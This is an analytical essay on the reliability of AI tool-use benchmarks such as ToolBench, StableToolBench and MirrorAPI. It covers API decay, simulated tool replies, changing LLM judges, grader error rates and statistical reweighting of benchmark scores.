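LiveMCPBench (Mo and colleagues) repeats an estimate that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs are no longer available. The estimate comes from tests by Guo and colleagues, and it overstates the decay. In 4,247 cases, the call failed because of how Guo and colleagues had processed their own copy of the documentation, which they later fixed. The other 4,906 failures make up 29.8% of the APIs. The share that still worked was therefore between 44.4% and 70.2%, depending on how many of the 4,247 would have answered a correct call.

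The published scores had changed too. These are pass rates on the 200 single-tool tasks:

| Agent | Published in 2023 | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, step by step | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| ChatGPT, tree search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, step by step | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

(The paper describes the first change as a fall of 32.5%, but 41.5 to 35.2 is a fall of 15%, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

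ToolLLaMA went from slightly ahead of ChatGPT to 19 points behind. Dead APIs alone are unlikely to explain this, since both agents relied on the same marketplace. A software fault may have contributed. In September 2024, the project's code page, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), reported problems in the program that ran ToolLLaMA. After the fix, its overall StableToolBench score rose from 33.9% to 48.2% with step-by-step prompting and from 46.6% to 54.6% with the tree search. If the reproduction used the same faulty program, the fault caused some of the apparent decay. A paper that copies ToolLLaMA's score from the original StableToolBench paper will also report a score up to 14 points lower than one that copies it from the code page.

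The telecom equipment maker Nokia bought the RapidAPI marketplace in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Nokia buys world's largest API hub to cash in on 5G* (2024). Nokia also acquired the research and development unit. The company behind RapidAPI had served four million developers and reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2022, but apparently tried to grow too fast, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia's new API strategy does not 'feed developers the telco story'*.

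The marketplace is still running. Slashdot's *Nokia API Hub Description*, an undated software directory entry, lists it as Nokia API Hub at its old web address, and Kwak and colleagues used it for their 2025 benchmark. But its purpose may be shifting. Nokia (2025) presented the purchase as part of a plan to give developers access to phone network functions. If that plan changes what developers list, a new crawl would collect a different mix of tools than ToolBench's did in 2023, even though both would be labelled RapidAPI. No one seems to have published a comparison of the catalogue before and after the sale.

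### Stored replies and imitated APIs

StableToolBench replaces the live marketplace with a server that first checks for a stored reply to exactly the same call. If there is none, it calls the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples. The server then saves the new reply for next time.

The cache held 164,980 stored replies in February 2024. It matches calls exactly, so a request for the weather in "Houston" would not match a stored request for "Houston, TX". Guo and colleagues measured how often the cache already had the reply an agent needed. The rate was about 12% with only the calls from ToolBench's original data. After they added calls from their own experiments, it was about 97% for the models whose earlier calls were in the cache and 76–91% for newer models.

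An agent that phrases its calls as OpenAI's models did in early 2024 gets mostly stored replies, while one that phrases them differently gets more simulated ones. Guo and colleagues don't show that this changes scores, but two agents in the same test may be using partly different tools. Two laboratories can also end up with different caches, since each can save replies from its own experiments.

The imitations are biased towards tools that work. The instructions tell GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field empty and give practical content, even if the stored examples are mostly error messages. A service that never worked properly can therefore become reliable when imitated, and an agent that sends a wrong value may still get a helpful answer.

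Three people compared 70 real replies with simulated ones for plausibility and could not reliably tell which were real. Guo and colleagues say that a simulated weather service only needs to return a reasonable temperature, so the test can show whether an agent uses a reply sensibly, but not whether the user would get the right forecast.

The server made scores more stable. Disabling half of the tools that still worked changed GPT-3.5's score with the tree search from 68.1% to 67.3%, well within the normal variation. But the benchmark no longer tests how agents handle services that go down, a problem real users still face.

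### The 765 tasks that remained

Guo and colleagues decided once, for all agents, which tasks were solvable, so that the judge's verdicts on this could not vary. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 voted on each of the 1,100 test tasks, and 765 remained. According to the paper, a task needed the approval of "more than two" of the three models, which would mean all three, but according to the code page, a majority was enough.

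The filter removed far more of the tasks that combine tools:

| Tasks | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 600 | 474 | 79% |
| Several tools from one category | 400 | 230 | 58% |
| Several tools from one collection | 100 | 61 | 61% |

Discarding tasks raised the share of single-tool tasks in the test from 55% to 62%. Many of the discarded tasks were probably incoherent, which would fit the faults that Iskander and colleagues found in ToolBench's combined requests. But the models also had to reject any request that lacked necessary information. An assistant should respond to such a request by asking for that information, and the repaired benchmark doesn't test whether it does.

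The three models also made mistakes, matching human annotators on 71–82% of 100 test questions about solvability. Iskander and colleagues had cleaned ToolBench's test set differently and kept 420 tasks, so a paper that uses a cleaned version of ToolBench should specify which one.

### A new judge, and then another

GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as StableToolBench's judge. Guo and colleagues checked both against human annotators on 50 decisions about whether an answer solved the task. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 37 and GPT-3.5 on 34, too small a difference to show that the new judge was better at this. There was stronger evidence that it was better at choosing between two attempts, where it was right on 39 of 50 and GPT-3.5 on 28.

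The ranking also changed with the version of GPT-4 Turbo used for grading. With the tree search, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 69.7% to 68.1% when the preview version graded. After Guo and colleagues switched to the April 2024 version, GPT-3.5 led by 63.0% to 58.5%. They had run the agents in February and apparently regraded the same attempts in May.

They switched because they found that the preview version could give unstable verdicts. Yet in a copy of the code page from March 2025, the instructions for new users still list the preview version as the standard judge. Anyone who follows them and compares the result with the table on the same page will be comparing scores from two different judges.

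The paper's scoring formula is also misleading. The judge labels each answer solved, unsolved or unsure, and the paper says that these earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points. A clear failure would then earn more than an unclear result. The published scores show that the paper has swapped the last two values:

- On the 61 tasks that use tools from one collection, GPT-4 scored 66.4% with the tree search. The judge graded each answer three times, which makes 183 points available, and 66.4% of 183 is 121.5. The total can only end in a half if the judge awarded half points.
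- When Guo and colleagues regraded ToolBench's released runs for the MirrorAPI paper, ToolLLaMA scored 0.0% on the same 61 tasks. If failures earned half a point, this would require the judge to have been unsure about every answer, all three times.

If both papers used the same rule, the half points must go to the unsure answers. But anyone who wrote scoring software from the paper's text alone would give half points to failed answers.

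The regrading used a third judge, GPT-4o, and produced the 18.5% for GPT-4. Guo and colleagues think GPT-4o is much stricter than GPT-3.5, and they note that many tools were failing during these runs. They also say the ranking of the models stayed the same. GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA did keep their order, but ToolLLaMA's two methods now score almost the same. In 2023, tree search raised ToolLLaMA's pass rate from 29.0% to 66.7%. In the regraded runs, ToolLLaMA scored 8.2% with tree search and 8.4% without.

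### MirrorAPI, a simulator trained on real replies

When a general model such as GPT-4 Turbo simulates an API, its responses can look right without matching the real service's behavior. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, MirrorAPI, on responses from real APIs.

They crawled RapidAPI again, kept the APIs that answered a test call, and sent each one 200 requests written by language models. They removed most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of a missing or incorrect parameter. They then removed replies that did not fit the documentation and had GPT-4o write extra examples for APIs with few replies. The training set had 95,272 pairs of requests and replies from 7,437 APIs.

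Each step is reasonable for training a simulator, but together they favour APIs that still ran in 2024 and behaved as documented. The second condition removes many of the misleading descriptions that make real tools hard to use. The simulator can reject a badly formed request, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce connection failures.

MirrorAPI imitates the APIs in its training data much better than others. On BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100, its replies scored 74–86 against real replies from those APIs, but only 36 for successful calls to other APIs. Guo and colleagues also tested agents on 158 new requests, after excluding every request that involved a broken tool. The scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real services, which is good evidence that it can stand in for working tools. The test doesn't show whether it can stand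 in for broken ones.

Making the tools more reliable seems to have removed the main benefit of the tree search. ToolLLaMA's average scores with and without it show the change:

| Test | Step by step | Tree search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, 2023 | 29.0% | 66.7% | 37.7 |
| StableToolBench, 2024, after the software fix | 48.2% | 54.6% | 6.4 |
| StableToolBench with MirrorAPI, 2025 | 22.8% | 22.9% | 0.1 |

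The search helps an agent recover from failed calls, so it helps less when calls rarely fail. Guo and colleagues give this explanation for the small gains in their 2025 results. The judge also changed each time, so the table can't show how much of the decline came from the tools. But a developer deciding whether to pay for the many extra calls would choose to do so based on the first row alone and decide against it based on the last.

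The MirrorAPI paper introduced a second score, which measures only whether the final answer covers the whole request. Its judge treats the answer's information as accurate unless it contains a severe factual error. GPT-4o with the tree search gets 45.3% on this score and 30.9% on the older one.

### GPT-4 leads overall and trails on one group

Even with one judge, one set of tools and one method, the order of two models can depend on which tasks a paper reports. These are the step-by-step results from StableToolBench:

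| Task group | Tasks | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, in ToolLLaMA's training data | 163 | 52.2% | 45.5% | −6.7 |
| One tool, new but from a familiar category | 158 | 53.6% | 48.8% | −4.8 |
| One tool, from a new category | 153 | 47.3% | 57.4% | +10.1 |
| Several tools, familiar category | 106 | 35.8% | 46.5% | +10.7 |
| Several tools, new category | 124 | 42.5% | 43.0% | +0.5 |
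| Several tools from one collection | 61 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 0.0 |
| Plain average of the groups | 765 | 46.6% | 48.2% | +1.6 |

GPT-4's overall lead is the average of the last column:

(−6.7 − 4.8 + 10.1 + 10.7 + 0.5 + 0.0) / 6 ≈ 1.6 points

A paper that reported only the first group would show GPT-3.5 ahead by almost seven points. Guo and colleagues used only this group for some of their experiments because it was cheaper than running all six. For a user who needs only one tool at a time, the relevant score is the average of the first three rows, where GPT-3.5 leads by half a point.

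Neither model has a secure lead. The paper gives margins of about one point for the overall scores, but these only show how much the verdicts varied when the judge graded the same answers again. They leave out the chance involved in which tasks happened to be in the test. With 163 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 163) ≈ 5.5 points

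so the 6.7-point deficit is only 1.2 standard errors. The same calculation for the overall average gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, larger than the 1.6-point lead. (Both models attempted the same tasks, which may make the true errors somewhat smaller.) Two papers could easily disagree about which model is better without either having made a mistake.

### One name, several tests

ToolLLaMA's average pass rate on ToolBench was 66.7% when it was given the right tools and 67.3% when it relied on a retriever to find them. The two set-ups are not interchangeable, because the pass rates for individual groups changed by between −8.5 and +7.0 points, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

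The result also depended on a retriever trained for this catalogue. The retriever scored 84.9 out of 100 on how well it ranked the right tools, compared with 45.4 for a general-purpose model from OpenAI and 17.0 for a keyword search. ToolLLaMA would probably have done much worse with either of those.

The choice of retriever can change a model's score considerably. Wizwand's *Tool Calling on StableToolBench I3-Inst*, a page that collects scores from papers, lists six retrieval methods from January 2026, all with Qwen3-30B as the base model. Their scores range from 28.6% to 48.3% on tasks that each use tools from one collection. If all six were tested on the 61 tasks in StableToolBench's version of this group, the best method beat the second best, which scored 41.0%, by about four or five tasks, which could be chance. The gap of about 20 points between the best and the worst is harder to attribute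 to chance. Someone who cited one of these figures as Qwen3-30B's score could therefore report a number as low as 28.6% or as high as 48.3%, depending on the retrieval method.

Two StableToolBench scores may not be comparable, because papers that use the benchmark don't always report the same measure. The aggregator Wizwand lists solvable pass rates, success rates and an F1 score under the benchmark's name. The F1 score combines the share of an agent's choices that were right with the share of the right choices that it found. One entry measures how well a model imitates APIs rather than how well an agent performs. Aggregators can mislabel results, so readers should check the original papers before relying on any of these numbers.

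Smaller settings vary too. ToolBench cut long tool replies at 1,024 tokens, while the 2025 experiments with MirrorAPI allowed 2,048. An agent could therefore do better in the later test just because it received more of each long reply.

Even the name ToolBench is ambiguous, because two benchmarks share it: the one by Qin and colleagues, and a much smaller one, with 8 tools and 232 APIs, that Xu and colleagues published in 2023. Researchers confuse the two. A 2026 audit of tool-use benchmarks cites them separately, but its reference list gives the smaller one the document number of the paper by Qin and colleagues.

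### How often are the graders wrong?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks. Three experts read records of agents' attempts at tasks from these benchmarks and decided whether each attempt had succeeded. They disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of 496 cases (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Attempts checked | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
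| τ²-bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the others. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly said $708. The agent failed because the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the grader checked that the shop's records were unchanged.

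These examples are convincing, but the overall rate is less certain. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested one agent on each benchmark and don't explain how they chose the 200 BFCL tasks or the 89 from MCP-Atlas. The review took 89 hours of the experts' time, so if all three read every record, each averaged less than four minutes per record. The audit contains mistakes, such as presenting the flight task as part of a retail test. The team is also promoting a new benchmark, for which it reports 95.5% agreement with experts. The audit did not cover ToolBench or StableToolBench, so the 18.5% can't serve as an error rate for either.

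An error rate also doesn't show whether a ranking is wrong. That depends on whether the errors affect some agents more than others, which can't be measured from the audit because it used only one agent per benchmark.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. This spread reflects changes in both the agent's behavior and the grading criteria, because the grading software had a language model write new criteria for every task in every run. The software also used GPT-4.1 mini by default, a weaker judge than the benchmark's makers recommend.

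This is a surprising amount of variation. If the agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 points

Real tasks should vary less than this, because some are reliably easy for a given agent and others reliably hard. The observed variation is at least as large, which may mean that something affected many tasks at once, such as a server outage during a run. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.4 × √2 ≈ 7.6 points. Two papers that each report a single run of LiveMCPBench could therefore give scores ten points apart for the same agent through ordinary variation between runs.

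### Agreement between related benchmarks

Many tool-use benchmarks are closely related, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. StableToolBench reuses ToolBench's catalogue and tasks, and the MirrorAPI version takes most of its test from StableToolBench. Blankenstein and colleagues used ToolBench's listings to study biased choice. Kwak and colleagues wrote new tasks but took their APIs from RapidAPI, and Zhang and Zhu took half of their APIs from there too. Guo and colleagues observe that most environments for testing tool use rely on public tools such as RapidAPI's.

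If RapidAPI's tools are easier than the ones a company uses, all these benchmarks will tend to overstate how well an agent would do with the company's tools, and averaging their scores will not correct this. Suppose each benchmark overstates an agent's success by 8 points for this reason and also has an independent random error of typically 4 points. Averaging four of them reduces the random error to 4 / √4 = 2 points but leaves the 8-point overstatement unchanged.

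OpenAI's models are another common factor. In StableToolBench, ChatGPT wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo both simulated the missing tools and graded the answers. If these models share a bias toward a certain style of call or answer, it could affect several stages of the test, as well as other benchmarks that use the models in the same way.

Agreement between related benchmarks is still somewhat useful. If an agent leads on both ToolBench and the benchmark by Kwak and colleagues, its lead probably doesn't come from a quirk of one set of requests. Testing whether the lead depends on RapidAPI would require a benchmark with tools from elsewhere, such as the simulated business software that Banerjee and colleagues use, and preferably a grader that doesn't rely on the same language models.

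## How can the bias be measured and corrected?

If a benchmark's results are published separately for each kind of task, users can reweight them to correct for a wrong mix of tasks. Reweighting doesn't help if some kinds of task are missing or if the tasks built from marketplace APIs are unusually easy. Measuring how much these problems matter requires at least a small test on the user's own tools.

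### From 77% to 60.5%

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent succeeds on 80% of read tasks and 50% of write tasks. In a benchmark built from a public catalogue, 90% of the tasks are reads and 10% are writes. At a certain workplace, 35% are reads and 65% are writes. The weighted-score formula gives

catalogue: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 50% = 77%

workplace: 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 50% = 60.5%

The agent is equally good at each kind of task in both places, so the whole gap of 16.5 points comes from the mix.

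A different mix of reads and writes can also change which agent scores higher. A second agent that succeeds on 74% of reads and 62% of writes would score lower than the first agent on the catalogue's mix, at 72.8%, but higher on the workplace's mix, at 66.2%. The first agent scores higher only where reads make up more than two thirds of the work.

Reweighting often leaves rankings unchanged, though. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) recomputed scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, with three sets of weights chosen in advance. Doubling the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects lowered the leading model's score from 79.7% to 77.6% but didn't change the ranking. The leader was about ten points ahead of the runner-up under all three sets of weights, and reweighting would more easily change the order of models with closer scores.

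The corrected score also depends on where the weights come from. The invented workplace's mix of requests happens to be close to Stein's download figures for MCP tools, where action tools make up 64.8% of downloads. They make up only 36.0% of published tools, and if writes were given that weight, the agent would score 69.2%. A company's own record of what its staff ask for is a better source of weights than either figure.

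Reweighting also makes a score less precise. If only 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are write tasks and reweighting makes them count for 65% of the score, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.3 points. A benchmark builder who expects readers to reweight should therefore include a larger share of write tasks than the catalogue does.

### When a fifth of the work is missing

If a fifth of the workplace's tasks have no counterpart in the catalogue, the 60.5% applies only to the other four-fifths, which contribute 0.8 × 60.5% = 48.4 points to the true score. The missing tasks add nothing if the agent fails them all and 20 points if it completes them all, so the true score is between 48.4% and 68.4%.

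Economists use the term partial identification for cases where the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the reasoning for surveys with missing answers. The range is as wide as the missing share, and a larger sample doesn't shrink it. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the same method to ways of matching reviewers with papers, filling in the lowest and then the highest possible rating where the existing data have no coverage.

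Anyone who quotes 60.5% for the whole workplace assumes that the agent does equally well on the missing tasks. Manski argues that the equivalent assumption in surveys, that data are "missing at random", is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. The assumption is doubtful here too, because private tools may well be harder to use.

The range narrows if we also assume that the agent does no better on the missing tasks than on ordinary write tasks. The upper limit then falls to 48.4 + 0.2 × 50 = 58.4%, which rules out 60.5%. But some readers will reject that assumption. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

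A range of 20 points is wide, but it can still settle some decisions. A company that needs a success rate of 75% can reject this agent, since even the upper limit is too low. However, Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who helped to propose similar worst-case calculations in 1954, later dismissed their results as too large to be of use.

A more modest option is to report 60.5% for the covered four fifths and make no claim about the rest. *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) lists this as an alternative to extrapolating with a statistical model. Extrapolation is risky even when the model fits well. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) describes an HIV trial that admits only patients whose count of an immune cell is below a set level. The trial provides no information about patients above that level,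 even if researchers know exactly how the treatment's effect varies below it. Results from tasks of up to five calls are similarly weak evidence about tasks of thirty calls.

### Are tasks with the same label equally hard?

Reweighting assumes that the agent's success rate on each kind of task is the same in the catalogue as in the target. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) discusses the equivalent assumption for applying the results of a medical trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. Reweighting the results by New York's age groups works if people of the same age respond to the treatment the same way in both cities.

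Reweighting may fail if the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Suppose Los Angeles and New York have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers can't tell from the figures alone which correction is right, because that depends on why the populations differ.

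ToolBench's GET and POST labels could cause the same problem. If a company's developers often use POST for lookups, reweighting by request method will lower the agent's score for no good reason.

A correct label can also be too broad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent completes 60% of short write tasks and 20% of long ones. Three quarters of the catalogue's writes are short, which gives the 50% in the example. If only a quarter of the workplace's writes are short, the agent will complete 30% of all writes there, and its overall score will be 0.35 × 80% + 0.65 × 30% = 47.5%, which is 13 points below the reweighted score of 60.5%.

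The company can test for this with a small sample of its own tasks. It might draw 60 write tasks at random from its records, set them up in a copy of its systems, and run the agent with the same software and grading rules as the benchmark. Suppose the agent completes 18 of the 60 (30%), compared with 50 of the benchmark's 100. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 60) ≈ 7.7 points

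so the gap of 20 points is 2.6 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. If the agent had completed 24 of the 60, the gap of 10 points could easily have been chance. A sample of this size can reveal a large difference in difficulty, but it can't show that there is none.

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a target population into unrepresented, underrepresented and well-represented groups. A company could sort its tasks the same way and do most of its testing on the first two groups.

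With a somewhat larger sample, the company might not need the correction. If it tested the agent on 200 tasks drawn at random from all its requests, the standard error would be at most 3.5 points, about the same as for the reweighted score. The sample would also include the missing fifth, and the company would not have to assume anything about difficulty. The public benchmark would still help narrow a long list of agents to a few worth testing.

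### Other remedies and their side effects

Benchmark builders can also reduce the bias themselves, but each method has drawbacks:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw with a published seed | Builders picking tools that suit them | Obscure tools count as much as popular ones |
| Removing duplicates | One function counting many times | Agents no longer have to choose between similar tools |
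| Reporting by kind of task | Hidden weights | Small groups give noisy scores, and authors can highlight the best one |
| Synthetic tools | Missing kinds of tool, and services that fail | Tools behave as their builder expects, often too neatly |
| Choosing domains from the top down | The catalogue deciding what the test covers | The result depends on someone's list of domains |

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. Afsar published the seed and a digital fingerprint of the exact server list, which would reveal whether a later draw used a changed list. A builder could still try several seeds and keep the most convenient result, unless they announce the seed before collecting the list.

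*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covered both popular and obscure servers by sampling 50 from each of three popularity ranges on Smithery: the top 50, ranks 201 to 250, and ranks 1,001 to 1,050. An unweighted average over such a sample gives the top 50 only a third of the weight, even if they receive most of the use, so the sample must be reweighted to describe typical use.

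Duplicates are easy to miss. In an early version of Afsar's study, the software removed repeats within each file but missed those across files, which inflated one figure by 14 points. Removing near-duplicates would also make a search test too easy. A sensible compromise is to leave them in the list the agent searches but count each function only once when choosing tasks.

Synthetic tools are most useful for payments, permissions and other actions that researchers can't safely test on live systems. They won't make a benchmark representative unless their proportions are also right. Bean and colleagues raise this concern about synthetic examples, which 47.5% of the benchmarks they reviewed use to increase their size. Synthetic tools may also be unrealistically reliable, as with StableToolBench's simulated replies.

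### Starting from the work

A builder who chooses domains from the top down lists the kinds of work that matter before looking for tools. Such a list can also measure the bias in existing benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) took 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in O\*NET.

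Most of the tasks are in computing and mathematics, which make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. These figures don't measure the bias of marketplace benchmarks, because none of the 43 benchmarks draws its tools from RapidAPI or an MCP registry. The same method would work for marketplace benchmarks, though.

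Employment is only one possible target. Programmers use agents far more than most workers do, so a benchmark of current use should give computing a share much larger than 7.6%. Employment is a better guide to where agents might be useful later.

In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) started from occupational tasks and matched them to MCP servers. They used a language model to describe each of 1,520 servers on Smithery, compared the descriptions with O\*NET tasks, and kept the pairs whose meanings were similar enough. For each scenario, a model received an occupation and three matched task-server pairs, then wrote a request and the tool calls that request should require.

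In one scenario, a personnel specialist wants to test an employee's Python skills. The agent has to find the employee's record, check her leave balance, write a quiz question and schedule the exam. This resembles real work, though the leave check may have been included mainly because a leave-tracking server was available.

Somerstep and colleagues also filtered the servers by quality. They could connect to 627 of the 1,520 without buying anything or obtaining a special key. A language model then called each tool on those servers with realistic inputs and judged whether the reply was real data that fitted the tool's stated purpose. Of the 8,233 tools, 2,763 (34%) passed, and 416 servers had at least one passing tool.

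This check is stricter than ToolBench's, but it may favour tools that only read data, since a tool that edits a record needs a suitable record to edit. Of the 416 servers, 285 only read or process data and 131 can change something. The same figures are not available for the servers before filtering, so the filter's effect on this balance is unknown.

Its effect on subject matter is clearer. O\*NET lists 137 categories of workplace software, such as accounting software. The unfiltered servers matched 21 of them, and the servers that passed the connection test matched 13. A looser method that also searched for named products, such as QuickBooks, matched 65 categories before filtering and 49 after. Many kinds of workplace software therefore had no matching server even before filtering. A benchmark that starts from a catalogue would never reveal these gaps, because it has no outside list for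 comparison.

The catalogue still affected the final test, because each of the test's nine occupations had to have enough matching servers as well as appear often in a large set of ChatGPT conversations. In the published runs, one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the scenarios, simulated both the tools and the user, and took the test. It got about 60% of the required tool calls right, but another model might do worse on the same scenarios.

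Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) chose the domains for *SaaSBench* by starting from the software market instead of from occupations. The benchmark tests whether agents can build business software rather than call tools, but a tool-use benchmark could choose its domains the same way. The team began with broad market segments, using industry analysts' categories and advice from experts, and divided them into 30 categories in six families. They compared all 435 pairs of categories on four points: the business objects involved, the users, the patterns of reading and writing data, and the main engineering problem. The categories differed on all four points in 421 pairs and on three points in the other 14.

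A category also needed an open-source product that the researchers could build and run, so the supply of such products limited this benchmark too. Each of the 30 categories has one equally weighted task, so a habit-tracking game counts as much as electronic health records.

Because Ren and colleagues publish scores for each family, readers can choose other weights. These are the scores for Claude Opus 4.7 with two different agent programs:

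| Agent program | Customer and growth (7 tasks) | Data and content (5 tasks) | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36.2% | 7.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude Code | 21.5% | 37.1% | 20.7% |

Claude Code is slightly ahead overall, but a team that builds only customer-facing products might choose OpenHands. With seven tasks, that lead could be due to chance. Top-down selection gave these categories a clear basis, but one product per category is too few to score each family reliably.

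### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can estimate much of the bias themselves if a paper gives them four things:

- *The source lists and the date of each copy, with the tool descriptions saved.* A registry's name and a date are not enough to rebuild the set of tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry and found no tool definitions in any of them. Dates need checking too. Somerstep and colleagues date their server counts to February 2025, before the release of the Kimi K2 model that they mention using for the checks.
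- *Every exclusion, with its count.* Stein gives one total for several rules, which together reduced 73,338 possible servers to 19,388, so readers can't tell which rule removed the most. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) is easier to follow: 31,326 of 49,562 registry records qualified, the researchers set aside 50 for a trial run, and they drew 1,000 of the rest at random. Counting the read and write tools that each rule removed would help further.
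- *The shares of tools and tasks by category, by language, and by read or write.* The paper should give the language of the requests separately from that of the tools, and the number of tasks, success rate and margin of error for each group. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- *The share of tools still working, with the date and method of the check.* *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* tested the same 1,000 addresses on 24 October and 24 November 2026 and kept the failures in the count. Replacing dead tools with live ones would hide the decay. The date matters because, as *Exposed by Design* found, the share can change within days.
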